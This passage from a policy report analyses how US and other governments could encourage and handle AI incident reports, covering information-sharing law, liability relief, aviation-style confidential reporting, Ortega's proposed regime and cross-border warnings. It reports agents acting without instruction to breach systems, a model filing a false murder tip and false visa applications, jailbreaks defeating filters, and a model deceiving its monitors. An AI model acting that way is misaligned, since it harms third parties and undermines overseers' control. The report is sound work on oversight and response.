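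The House has passed a defence bill whose Section 1706 would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations support the section and that the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill in July. The defence bill still faced an "uncertain and politically complicated future" as of 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

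It is unclear how much the lapses matter. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer who guessed that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. The six-week lapse in 2025 could have tested that guess, but CNAS gives no figures for sharing during that period. Companies with contracts or sector arrangements probably kept sharing under those. A developer relying only on the Act would be more exposed, because it might discover an incident in the week the law expires.

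### Four AI events under the Act

Congress wrote these definitions before chatbots became common, and CNAS notes that Homeland Security's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI. No court appears to have applied the definitions to such events, so the following table is an interpretation.

| Event | What a developer can probably share | What the Act probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
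| Thieves copy a model's weights | How they got in, the addresses they used and what they took | The company's reasons for having weak security |
| Someone discovers a jailbreak | The method, if it helps people attack computer systems | A method that only produces dangerous advice on other subjects |
| A user asks for help with a biological weapon | Nothing, unless the user also attacked a computer system | The question, the answer and the user's identity |
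| An agent acts without instruction | How it broke into a system and how to stop it | Actions that threaten no system, and why the agent took them |

Model theft fits the Act best, because it is an ordinary computer intrusion with an unusual target. The Act permits a warning about a theft well before the state reporting laws require one, since those laws cover theft only after someone has been injured or killed.

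It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. A method of defeating a "security control" counts as an indicator, but a security control is a safeguard that protects computer systems and their information. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 in June probably qualifies because it could help someone attack other people's systems. A jailbreak that only gets a model to explain how to make a poison might not, because it doesn't threaten a computer system. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and many people who experiment with jailbreaks do nothing more than that. A court might raise the same objection to sharing signs that someone is copying a model through its answers, which CNAS wants Congress to protect.

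The gap is largest for the biological-weapons query. Once the government has received an indicator, it may use it to prevent a specific threat to life, including an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. But a question about a pathogen isn't an indicator, so a developer would have to rely on something else to share it, such as the emergency exception for disclosing user data.

Whether an uninstructed agent's action counts as a threat under the statute depends on what the agent did. The statute defines a threat by its possible effect on an information system, so it shouldn't matter that no human intended the attack. The Hugging Face breach fits this definition fairly well. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police probably doesn't, because the model used a public form and risked harming an investigation rather than an information system.

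### From threats to relief

In October 2026, US officials emphasised punishment. The Super Intelligence Force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate remedies, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Its head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that developers are responsible if their products hack a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was also considering mandatory reporting.

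On 12 November, the task force met again, and its officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the standards agencies use to decide on enforcement may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing important information.

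The accounts of that meeting disagree about who would benefit. According to Bloomberg, the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force wanted regulators to spare companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Reuters also describes protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and lists the reporting standards for AI developers separately.

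The relief was probably meant mainly for victims. In the example above, it would protect the hospital from a regulator that thought its security was poor, so the hospital might report the attack sooner. The developer would still have the same reasons to delete the last two sentences of its report. Reuters mentions only "options", and Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026) notes that the government did not explain whether the new protection would replace or extend the 2015 Act. No agency is known to have announced a change in its enforcement as a result.

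Even an agency that followed the advice could offer only limited protection. It can promise not to take action itself, but it cannot stop a state attorney general or a hospital from suing. The government also usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, so after the 12-month pause in enforcement, the agency could still sue over an incident that a company had reported in the second month. To reassure a developer, the agency would have to promise never to penalise it for incidents reported during the pause.

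The FTC gives developers further reason for caution. It was already investigating several AI companies by the end of September, and Shorouk News reports that it prepared for legal action over the safety of their products in the days after that month's White House accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Super Intelligence Force and attended the November meeting.

The Justice Department created its own AI task force by a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force will organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and serve as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Super Intelligence Force plans to collect early warnings from developers and to set up a law-enforcement committee that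 includes the Justice Department and the FTC. A careful lawyer will ask whether an early warning could reach a prosecutor, and no published rule seems to answer that.

The Justice Department's aims include protecting American AI companies from foreign spies and criminals, so developers will often come to it as victims. The department also plans guidance on prosecuting AI-related conduct and evaluating companies' compliance. It could use that guidance to explain what credit a developer will get for promptly reporting its own failures.

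### What it takes to make reporting pay

A government can reduce penalties for companies that report, but that may not be enough to persuade them to do so. In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers an incident that nobody else has noticed and that has a 30% chance of coming to light if the developer doesn't report it. If it comes to light, the developer will pay a $10 million penalty and $20 million to victims. Reporting makes both payments certain unless the law reduces them.

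| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $30 million | $9 million | Silence |
| Half the penalty for a prompt report | $25 million | $9 million | Silence |
| No penalty for a prompt report | $20 million | $9 million | Silence |
| The same, plus a $40 million penalty for concealment | $20 million | $21 million | Report |
| No penalty for a prompt report, and a 70% chance of discovery | $20 million | $21 million | Report |
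| Full immunity, including from victims' claims | None | $9 million | Report |

A company expects to pay less by reporting than by concealing if V + (1 − c)F < p(V + F + S), where V is what the company owes victims, F is the ordinary penalty, c is the share of that penalty the government waives for a report, p is the chance of discovery if the company doesn't report, and S is the extra penalty for concealment. Full immunity also removes V from the left-hand side.

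Because the victims' claims are larger than the penalty, waiving the penalty doesn't change the developer's decision. The government could cancel the victims' claims, but that would make the hospital pay for the developer's mistake. Otherwise, the government has to punish concealment heavily or get better at discovering incidents. The maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation of the state reporting laws would add only $300,000 to the expected cost of concealing an incident.

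The example leaves out reputation and conscience, which affect what companies do. It also assumes that companies disclose everything when they report, but a company may report the break-in and leave out the unread alerts. Protecting the report's contents could therefore make companies more candid even if it did not change whether they reported.

US aviation offers a model for reducing penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration normally closes a case with a letter instead of a fine if an airline reports an inadvertent safety violation before the agency finds out, stops it immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. The programme does not protect the airline from lawsuits by passengers. A similar programme for AI could require a developer to notify the victim as well as the regulator.

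Other laws protect the report itself. Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, nobody may use a company's required incident report as evidence in court, or demand drafts that the company wrote solely to prepare it. The evidence behind the report remains available. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, the hospital's patients couldn't quote the report's sentence about unread alerts in court, but they could ask the court to order the developer to produce the alerts. German data-protection law bars the authorities from using a company's data-breach notice to fine it unless the company consents.

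A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published would exempt information that companies submit to the Justice Department or the FTC from public-records requests. Officials could use the information only to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. If the same rules applied to AI incidents, the government could use a report to stop a dangerous test but not to fine the company for it.

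### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because pilots would speak more freely to a body that couldn't suspend their licences.

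Anyone involved in aviation can report to NASA. Its staff may telephone the person for details, and they then remove the names and return a dated slip that proves when the person filed. The FAA's own regulations forbid it to use these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record one, but it will not fine the person or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

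- The person acted inadvertently.
- The violation didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence to hold a licence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person to have committed another violation in the past five years.
- The person reported within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

NASA doesn't keep everything confidential. It passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

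This scheme would suit AI near misses better than emergencies. A report without names can reveal a pattern, for example that agents at several companies keep finding the same kind of password file. But a hospital whose network an agent has just entered needs to know whose agent it was, and ten days is much too long to wait.

The exclusions would also matter more in AI than in aviation. If "accident" means any event that harms an outsider, the scheme would have excluded the Hugging Face breach and left the developer unprotected. Removing names would also hide identities less well, because there are only a handful of developers, compared with many thousands of pilots.

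Individual engineers would benefit most from a reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. An engineer who noticed that alerts had gone unread could tell a neutral body without asking the company's lawyers to approve every sentence. NIST comes closest to filling NASA's role because it has no power to fine anyone. But the report would need legal protection like that in aviation. Without it, the engineer would have to trust NIST not to pass the report to the Justice Department.

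### Whether protection rewards negligence

One objection is that a company will spend less on safety if it can escape punishment by confessing. The developer in the example saved money by postponing a fix, and a waiver would let it keep the savings. Its competitors, which paid for their fixes in May, would have good reason to resent that.

Lawmakers could answer by denying protection to reckless companies. That is fair, but some companies might still withhold information. On the first day of an incident, a lawyer can't predict whether a regulator will later call the failure to read two alerts careless or reckless, and may advise silence. Aviation's five-year rule is more predictable because pilots know whether the FAA has penalised them before. An AI rule could deny the waiver to a developer that had an incident with the same cause in the past two years, or that deleted logs after discovering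 the current one. Most developers would know at once whether either exclusion applied.

A deadline would also prevent companies from investigating for months and then claiming credit for candour. If a developer qualified for protection only by notifying the victim within 72 hours of discovering an incident, OpenAI could have qualified in the Hugging Face case but not in the Medicare case, where it waited at least 29 days. Anthropic would not have qualified in the case of the Philadelphia tip, because it waited nine days.

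But a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for problems. None of the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip would have counted against it. To address this, the FAA also counts from when a person *should* have become aware of the violation. That wording is vaguer, but in the example it would start the count at the first unread alert, which seems right.

Lawmakers may also want the protection to expire so that they can check whether it has produced more reports. Any expiry date should apply only to new incidents. A developer that reports shortly before that date needs to know that its protection will continue afterward, and the lapses of the 2015 Act have given companies good reason to doubt temporary protections.

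Letting victims sue answers the most serious form of the objection, because the developer still pays for the damage it caused. Judging by the invented figures, this would discourage some reports, and a heavier penalty for concealment would have to offset that. Barring the use of the report as evidence is a much smaller concession, because the hospital could still get the logs through the courts and would know from the report that they exist.

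## Receiving reports and acting on them in government

Legal protection may persuade a developer to report an incident, but the report prevents further harm only if the agency that receives it acts. In the Medicare case, news of the breach took about nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute from Services Australia's inbox. An agency can avoid much of this delay by deciding in advance who will do each job.

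### From arrival to lessons

| Job | What the agency has to settle | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Log the report | When it arrived and who is now responsible for it | A line that someone answers at any hour |
| Judge severity | Whether harm is continuing and how fast it is growing | A duty officer with authority to wake other people |
| Find who else is exposed | Which other models, systems or people share the weakness | Contacts at developers and in each sector |
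| Contain the harm | The narrowest step that would stop it | Legal power, or the developer's cooperation |
| Warn others | What each recipient needs in order to act | Permission to pass the report on |
| Investigate | Why it happened | Access to the logs and the model |
| Return lessons | What other developers should change | A way to describe the failure without exposing secrets |

The most severe report isn't always the one to handle first. Suppose three reports arrive together, a small team can deal with only one at a time, and each problem keeps causing losses until the team has finished with it. The figures in this example are invented.

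| Report | Cost of each hour's delay | Hours of work needed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent is inside a hospital's billing system | $100,000 | 4 |
| A jailbreak works on six companies' models | $60,000 | 1 |
| Someone has copied a model's weights | $10,000 | 5 |

If the team starts with the hospital and works down the list, the losses come to $800,000. If it warns the six companies first, they fall to $660,000, because the hospital waits one extra hour while the companies get their warning four hours sooner. The team generally loses least by starting with the report whose hourly cost, divided by the hours of work it needs, is highest. If patients were in danger, the hospital's hourly cost could easily exceed $240,000, and the hospital would come first. Nobody knows these costs precisely in the first hour, but the duty officer can usually tell which warnings are quick to send.

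Containment should be restrained as well as fast. The US export-control directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Blocking a single account or feature is easier to reverse and does less damage if the report is wrong. An agency without the power to order either step can still request it, and a developer that has just voluntarily reported a problem has some reason to agree.

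### A regime with a 24-hour deadline

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law that would cover everything from preparation before a model's release to repairs after an incident. The law would apply only to frontier models that the public can use, and only to threats to national security, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of control. Ortega, who works at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, bases most of the proposal on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Ortega argues for copying these rules because the worst accidents in those sectors could also kill thousands of people within months.

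Before releasing a model, the developer would write a national security case, a step-by-step argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The top claim might be that the model is not a serious cyber threat. The developer would support it with narrower claims, for example that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity training find and exploit a flaw in realistic conditions. Each narrower claim would need evidence, such as an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it.

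An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer discovers the model coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation, this contradicts the claim about unskilled attackers, and the developer must report it. Most user activity doesn't need to be reported because it doesn't weaken any of the claims.

Ortega prefers this to a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. A developer's staff might learn that someone plans to use the model to flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. Without a water engineer on call, they can't easily judge whether that could plausibly lead to serious harm. Writing a security case involves doing much of this thinking in advance. The definition Ortega prefers also covers events that hurt nobody, as nuclear rules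 do. In 2024 a US nuclear operator reported that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and at the latest within 24 hours of discovering the incident. It would call a phone line staffed around the clock or send a short form describing what led up to the incident, its effects and what the developer has done so far. US laboratories also have 24 hours to report an escaped organism, while nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours, depending on severity.

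If the harm is spreading, the agency coordinates containment. As a precedent, Ortega cites the closure of US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Once the danger has passed, the agency can demand documents, logs and access to the model to find out why the incident happened. It can also require every relevant developer to strengthen its security, including those that had no incident.

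In Ortega's worked example, a developer finds that someone has used its model to prepare sophisticated phishing emails to employees of an electricity grid. In its security case, the developer had conceded that the model could help with a cyberattack, but claimed that its safeguards would withstand jailbreaks. Six hours after the discovery, the developer phones the agency to describe the attack, the steps it has taken and what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not yet happened and gives the attacker's network addresses to law enforcement. Twenty days after the report, it opens an investigation and finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past the model's filter. The agency then orders developers who had overlooked phishing in their security cases to add it, and requires developers to test new models against similar jailbreaks before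 release.

In the example, other developers hear nothing about the jailbreak for at least 20 days, though it may work on their models too. The agency doesn't need to know why the filter failed before it warns them. It could forward the jailbreak on the first day, ask them to test it and search for anyone who has used it, and leave the investigation until later.

### How much depends on the security case

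A developer that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Almost any serious cyber event would weaken a claim that broad. But the developer's staff would again have to judge what counts as unacceptable, which is much the same difficulty Ortega finds in the OECD's definition. A good case therefore also needs narrow claims, which are easier to check against events.

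The word "weakens" also needs a threshold, which Ortega leaves for later research. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its safeguards are robust, which is odds of 19 to 1. If an event is k times as likely when the safeguards are not robust as when they are, then by Bayes' rule, observing it divides those odds by k.

- A vague complaint on an internet forum might have a k of 1.2. The developer's confidence falls to about 94%.
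- A working jailbreak from a stranger might have a k of 20. Its confidence falls to about 49%.

Both events weaken the claim, but only the jailbreak warrants a phone call to the government. A law could require a report once confidence drops below 80%, which here means a k of about 4.75. But the developer would be estimating k itself and would have an incentive to underestimate it. It would be more practical for the agency and the developer to write a few examples of reportable events under each claim when the agency reviews the case.

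The definition may also discourage testing. Kolt and colleagues warn in their 2024 reporting design that a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Under Ortega's regime, a test that a developer runs after release could weaken a claim and so count as an incident. A developer that wants to avoid incidents would therefore stop testing. The agency could prevent this by requiring tests on a fixed schedule.

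More seriously, the regime covers only models the public can use, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write security cases for internal use too. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both involved unreleased OpenAI models, so they would have had no security case for the breaches to weaken. After 2026, a law that left out internal use would miss many of the incidents that led people to call for one.

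### Whether an agency could do the work

In Ortega's example, government staff reproduce a jailbreak, study the model's internal calculations and build a new set of tests. This work takes rare skills, and Ortega leaves open whether any agency has them. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs enough security to protect what it receives, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They expect governments to need considerable time and talent to develop all four.

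The US centre that tests advanced models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), falls short on at least two of the four. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its annual funding at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its director was hired and fired within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely models perform.

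Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear its findings could be altered or suppressed for political reasons. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and a developer would have to consider that when deciding whether to send the centre an embarrassing report.

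CISA has experience handling cyber incidents around the clock, but it also has drawbacks as a place to send AI incident reports. GovExec (2026) reported in June that it had an acting director, Nick Andersen, and was preparing a binding directive on cyber threats that use AI. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these directives are meant to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. CISA could therefore use one to order an agency such as the State Department to close a hole in its website, but not to order a developer to stop an agent. The same presidential order also gave CISA a part in running a new clearinghouse for software flaws, so AI incident reports would have to compete with that work for staff.

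The number of reports depends mainly on the number of near misses. One estimate from healthcare is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If AI followed the same pattern, ten harmful incidents a year would come with as many as 3,000 near misses. Handling them at two hours each would take three or four full-time analysts. Even a small agency can afford that, provided the same people don't also have to answer the emergency line.

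### When a regulator should receive the report

The healthcare estimate comes from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares US reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The paper describes each system along seven dimensions and finds that one of them, whether the system aims to hold companies accountable or to help everyone learn, influences most of the others. Few systems do both, because people report less freely to an agency that may fine them.

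Regulators usually receive the reports that companies are legally required to make, mostly about deaths, serious injuries and similar harm. There is some evidence that mandatory reporting works. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%. In the Food and Drug Administration's main database, an estimated 90% of reports come from manufacturers that had to file them. But companies exploit vague rules. When car makers were unsure which safety-defect documents they had to hand over, some denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied.

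A regulator may also have a reason not to invite reports, because a rise in them can make it look as though it has failed. A body that doesn't regulate the industry has less reason to discourage reports and can make stronger promises to people who report. NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation, runs a confidential aviation reporting scheme that has received over two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had.

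However, the scheme has been hard to copy. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it achieved little. Frontier developers resemble the railways in some ways. They compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. A neutral body for AI would probably have to show early that reports lead to useful warnings, or its members would leave too.

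The table below applies the seven dimensions to AI. Most of the choices follow the patterns Wei and Heim found, but their paper does not cover emergencies or attacks on AI systems, so the entries on containment and urgent warnings go beyond it.

| Dimension | Serious incident | Near miss or newly found flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Accountability and stopping the harm | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Developers to a regulator | Developers, engineers and outside researchers to a body that cannot punish them |
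| Type of incident | Safety, security or violation of rights | The same |
| How far the risk has gone | Someone has suffered harm or soon will | Harm was possible |
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | The regulator knows who reported | The body removes names before sharing |
| What follows | Containment, investigation and orders | Urgent warnings and published lessons |

The harder cases fall between the two columns. A developer may find a jailbreak that works on every leading model, with no known use or harm so far. The report would naturally go to a neutral body, which can quickly warn the other developers. If a follow-up search finds that an attacker is already using the jailbreak against hospitals, a regulator or the police may need the report within the hour. The neutral body should therefore say in advance which facts it will pass on, because developers can accept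 a narrow exception they know about, but could stop reporting voluntarily after a single unexpected referral.

To protect a developer's reputation, Kolt and colleagues would hide its identity from rival companies and outside experts, but not from a government body that can protect the information. Different agencies could receive different material, with information about dangerous biology going to biosecurity officials and information about software flaws going to a cyber agency. To keep companies from backing out, they suggest that each pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. If a law made reporting compulsory, they would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and funding for the agencies that handle the reports.

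Under Ortega's regime, one agency receives reports, investigates them and orders changes, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules, and the FAA decides what airlines must change. Splitting the roles this way seems better for AI, because engineers are more likely to explain a mistake to investigators who can't penalise their company, and the regulator can still act on the published findings. A single agency would be faster during an emergency, so the split is most useful after the harm has stopped.

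### What the United States has built

By December 2026 the US government had several channels for reports, but most of them were narrow or unfinished.

| Channel | What it takes in | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) playbook | Voluntary reports of AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities | Published in 2025 |
| AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) | Threat information from companies and government | Called for in July 2025, still undecided in February 2026, with no known launch since |
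| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities | Taking in reports by July 2026 |
| NIST and the NSA | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses | Open to reports since October 2026 |
| Emil Michael's reporting process | Early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Assigned in October 2026, with no published process known |

The JCDC is CISA's partnership with industry, and its playbook explains how companies can volunteer information and what CISA may do with it. The playbook is written for cybersecurity, so it suits the theft of a model's weights much better than a false tip to the police.

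Gold Eagle is further along than the AI-ISAC. The Treasury set up this clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA under an executive order of June 2026. It brings AI developers together with providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The White House (2026) announced in July that it had begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities and coordinating the scans that verify them. Any office handling AI incidents would have to start with work much like this. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* adds that the Treasury already has an office that shares cyber threat information and coordinates responses to incidents in the financial sector.

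The announcement does not mention jailbreaks or agents that exceed their instructions, and the clearinghouse might handle them badly without some changes. The maker of a faulty program can usually issue a patch that protects everyone who installs it, but a jailbreak may work on models from six companies. Each company then has to find its own fix, and those fixes may all be incomplete. Gold Eagle could still forward a jailbreak report to the right people if it had that task and the contacts.

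The process assigned to Michael is meant to be broader. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It may be the only federal channel planned for reports such as a jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen, since Gold Eagle and the playbook deal with computer security, and the NIST and NSA guidance deals with actions that AI agents take without instructions. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton called incident reporting a central priority and said the process should let companies and agencies identify harm and coordinate their responses. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

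Michael's position makes the condition of independence harder to satisfy. As the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, he oversees its AI office, which plans to add new models to the platform that staff use, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Pentagon may be slow to demand the withdrawal of a new model it wants to use, and companies seeking contracts may play down failures. An advantage of the process is that the Pentagon can handle secrets and has experts available at night. The conflict of interest would matter less if Michael's office ran the emergency line and a different agency decided on penalties and withdrawals.

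Congress may make the Pentagon's role more formal. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. This would give at least some reports legal force, but developers without such contracts would presumably be exempt.

Clayton has described how officials responded to a report that Anthropic's model had submitted visa applications. He said they immediately told the company to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Developers should help the people they have harmed, but the model had used a public form, so there may have been little to patch. A duty officer who had sorted the incident by type would have asked Anthropic to list the false applications and check for others.

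The government also does not want to rely on companies' word. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said officials would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards, while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and enforce the rules.

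On 3 December the task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for carrying out September's White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models, including for unexpected access to other systems. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

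These steps could help with detection, where most of the delay occurred in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. None of the listed milestones covers whom a company must call when its monitoring finds something, or what the government will do next. If the task force's 120 days run from its October meeting, its recommendations are due around 12 February 2027. The New York and Illinois reporting laws take effect six weeks earlier, so state offices may receive mandatory reports before the federal government has explained its own process.

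### A new centre or the existing ones

The AI-ISAC may be unnecessary. The IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, argues for using existing centres. These centres already have members, contacts and confidentiality rules, which take years to build. A hospital or a bank is also more likely to read a warning from a centre it already knows.

Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which overlap. Having so many requirements makes the data hard to combine, and the extra paperwork discourages reports. Another AI body with its own form would add to the problem, particularly if a company had to file with it while still trying to stop an attack.

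The existing centres are organised by sector and concentrate on computer security. An analyst at a banking centre can warn banks about an agent that steals passwords, but may not know whether a jailbreak is new, which models are vulnerable to it or how to test for it safely. Developers that want to report how a model deceived its monitors have no obvious centre to contact. Wei and Heim describe a pesticide reporting system that could show how to combine sector centres with AI expertise. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state agencies all report through routes they know, and several organisations share what they learn.

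A small technical team could receive reports from AI developers, test them and write the warning, and the existing centres could send it to hospitals, banks and utilities. The team could sit inside an existing body, so it wouldn't need to recruit members. It would still need someone to answer the phone at night, but paying for that is a better use of a limited budget than setting up a new membership organisation.

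### When a state cannot pass a report on

Another difficulty is that a state office may not be free to share the reports it receives. California's SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't list rival developers, victims or other states' offices as recipients. An official could argue that it doesn't expressly forbid warning a hospital, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against sending the warning.

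The federal government can receive the report, so California could ask a federal agency to issue the warning. This would work only if the agency has a process for it, and it would add another handover while the harm continues. Officials who have never spoken to the developer would also be choosing who receives the warning.

The developer is usually free to share its own account of an incident, so the quickest remedy may be to ask for its consent on the reporting form. The form could have a separate box for technical facts, such as a vulnerable product, a time of access or a harmless test for a jailbreak, which the state could send at once to anyone at risk. The developer's name, its internal mistakes and its users' data would stay in the confidential part. Lawmakers could also let officials share the contents of the box without consent when someone's life or safety is in danger.

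## Warning other governments

If California's officials can't freely send an incident report to a hospital in their own state, a hospital abroad is even less likely to see it. Suppose a developer in San Francisco runs an agent on rented servers in Ireland. The agent breaks into a hospital in Kenya through a compromised university network in Brazil. Customers in Japan use the same model and might run into the same fault. A report filed in California would not reach the government of any of these four countries.

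Each government needs something different. Kenya's cyber agency needs the time of the break-in and the name of the server. Irish police may need to stop the hosting company from deleting its logs.

Often no law requires the developer to tell the country where the harm happened. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament in October 2026 that reporting breaches by their agents was currently their own choice. Both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

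### Three routes

The fastest way to warn other governments is for the developer to notify each one itself. The developer knows the most about the incident, and it doesn't need government permission to share its own account unless secrecy rules or export controls apply. But it has to find the right office in every country, probably outside working hours, and it may overlook countries where it has few customers. If governments agreed on which facts a warning should include, the developer could write one page and send it to all of them. The OECD has proposed compatible fields for incident reports, which each country can adapt.

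Governments can also pass reports to one another, but confidentiality law may stop them. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in a non-EU country, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection. If the AI Office investigated OpenAI and found traces of a break-in in Kenya, it could not use Article 78(5) to send the logs to Kenyan regulators unless such an arrangement with Kenya existed.

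Article 78(4) does not affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. An official could reasonably argue that this permits a warning that omits the logs, but a cautious one might still wait for a lawyer's opinion.

The third route is a direct line between two governments. The United States announced one with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, along with what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

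No public account seems to identify who operates the incident channel between the American and Australian governments on either side, or what kind of event should trigger a call, and there is no known case of anyone using it. Until the two governments settle those points, an American official with an urgent warning may be no better placed than OpenAI was when it emailed a public inbox in Canberra. The governments could start by each naming a duty officer, agreeing on a short list of events that justify a call, and testing the channel every month.

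Governments could also agree that calling to warn another government isn't an admission of fault. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice already applies that principle to companies' reports of serious incidents.

### What Australia has decided

Australia is trying to get developers to warn it directly. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. His department carried out the review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, whose handling of OpenAI's email was in question. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). So outsiders can't see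 what the review concluded about the agency's delays.

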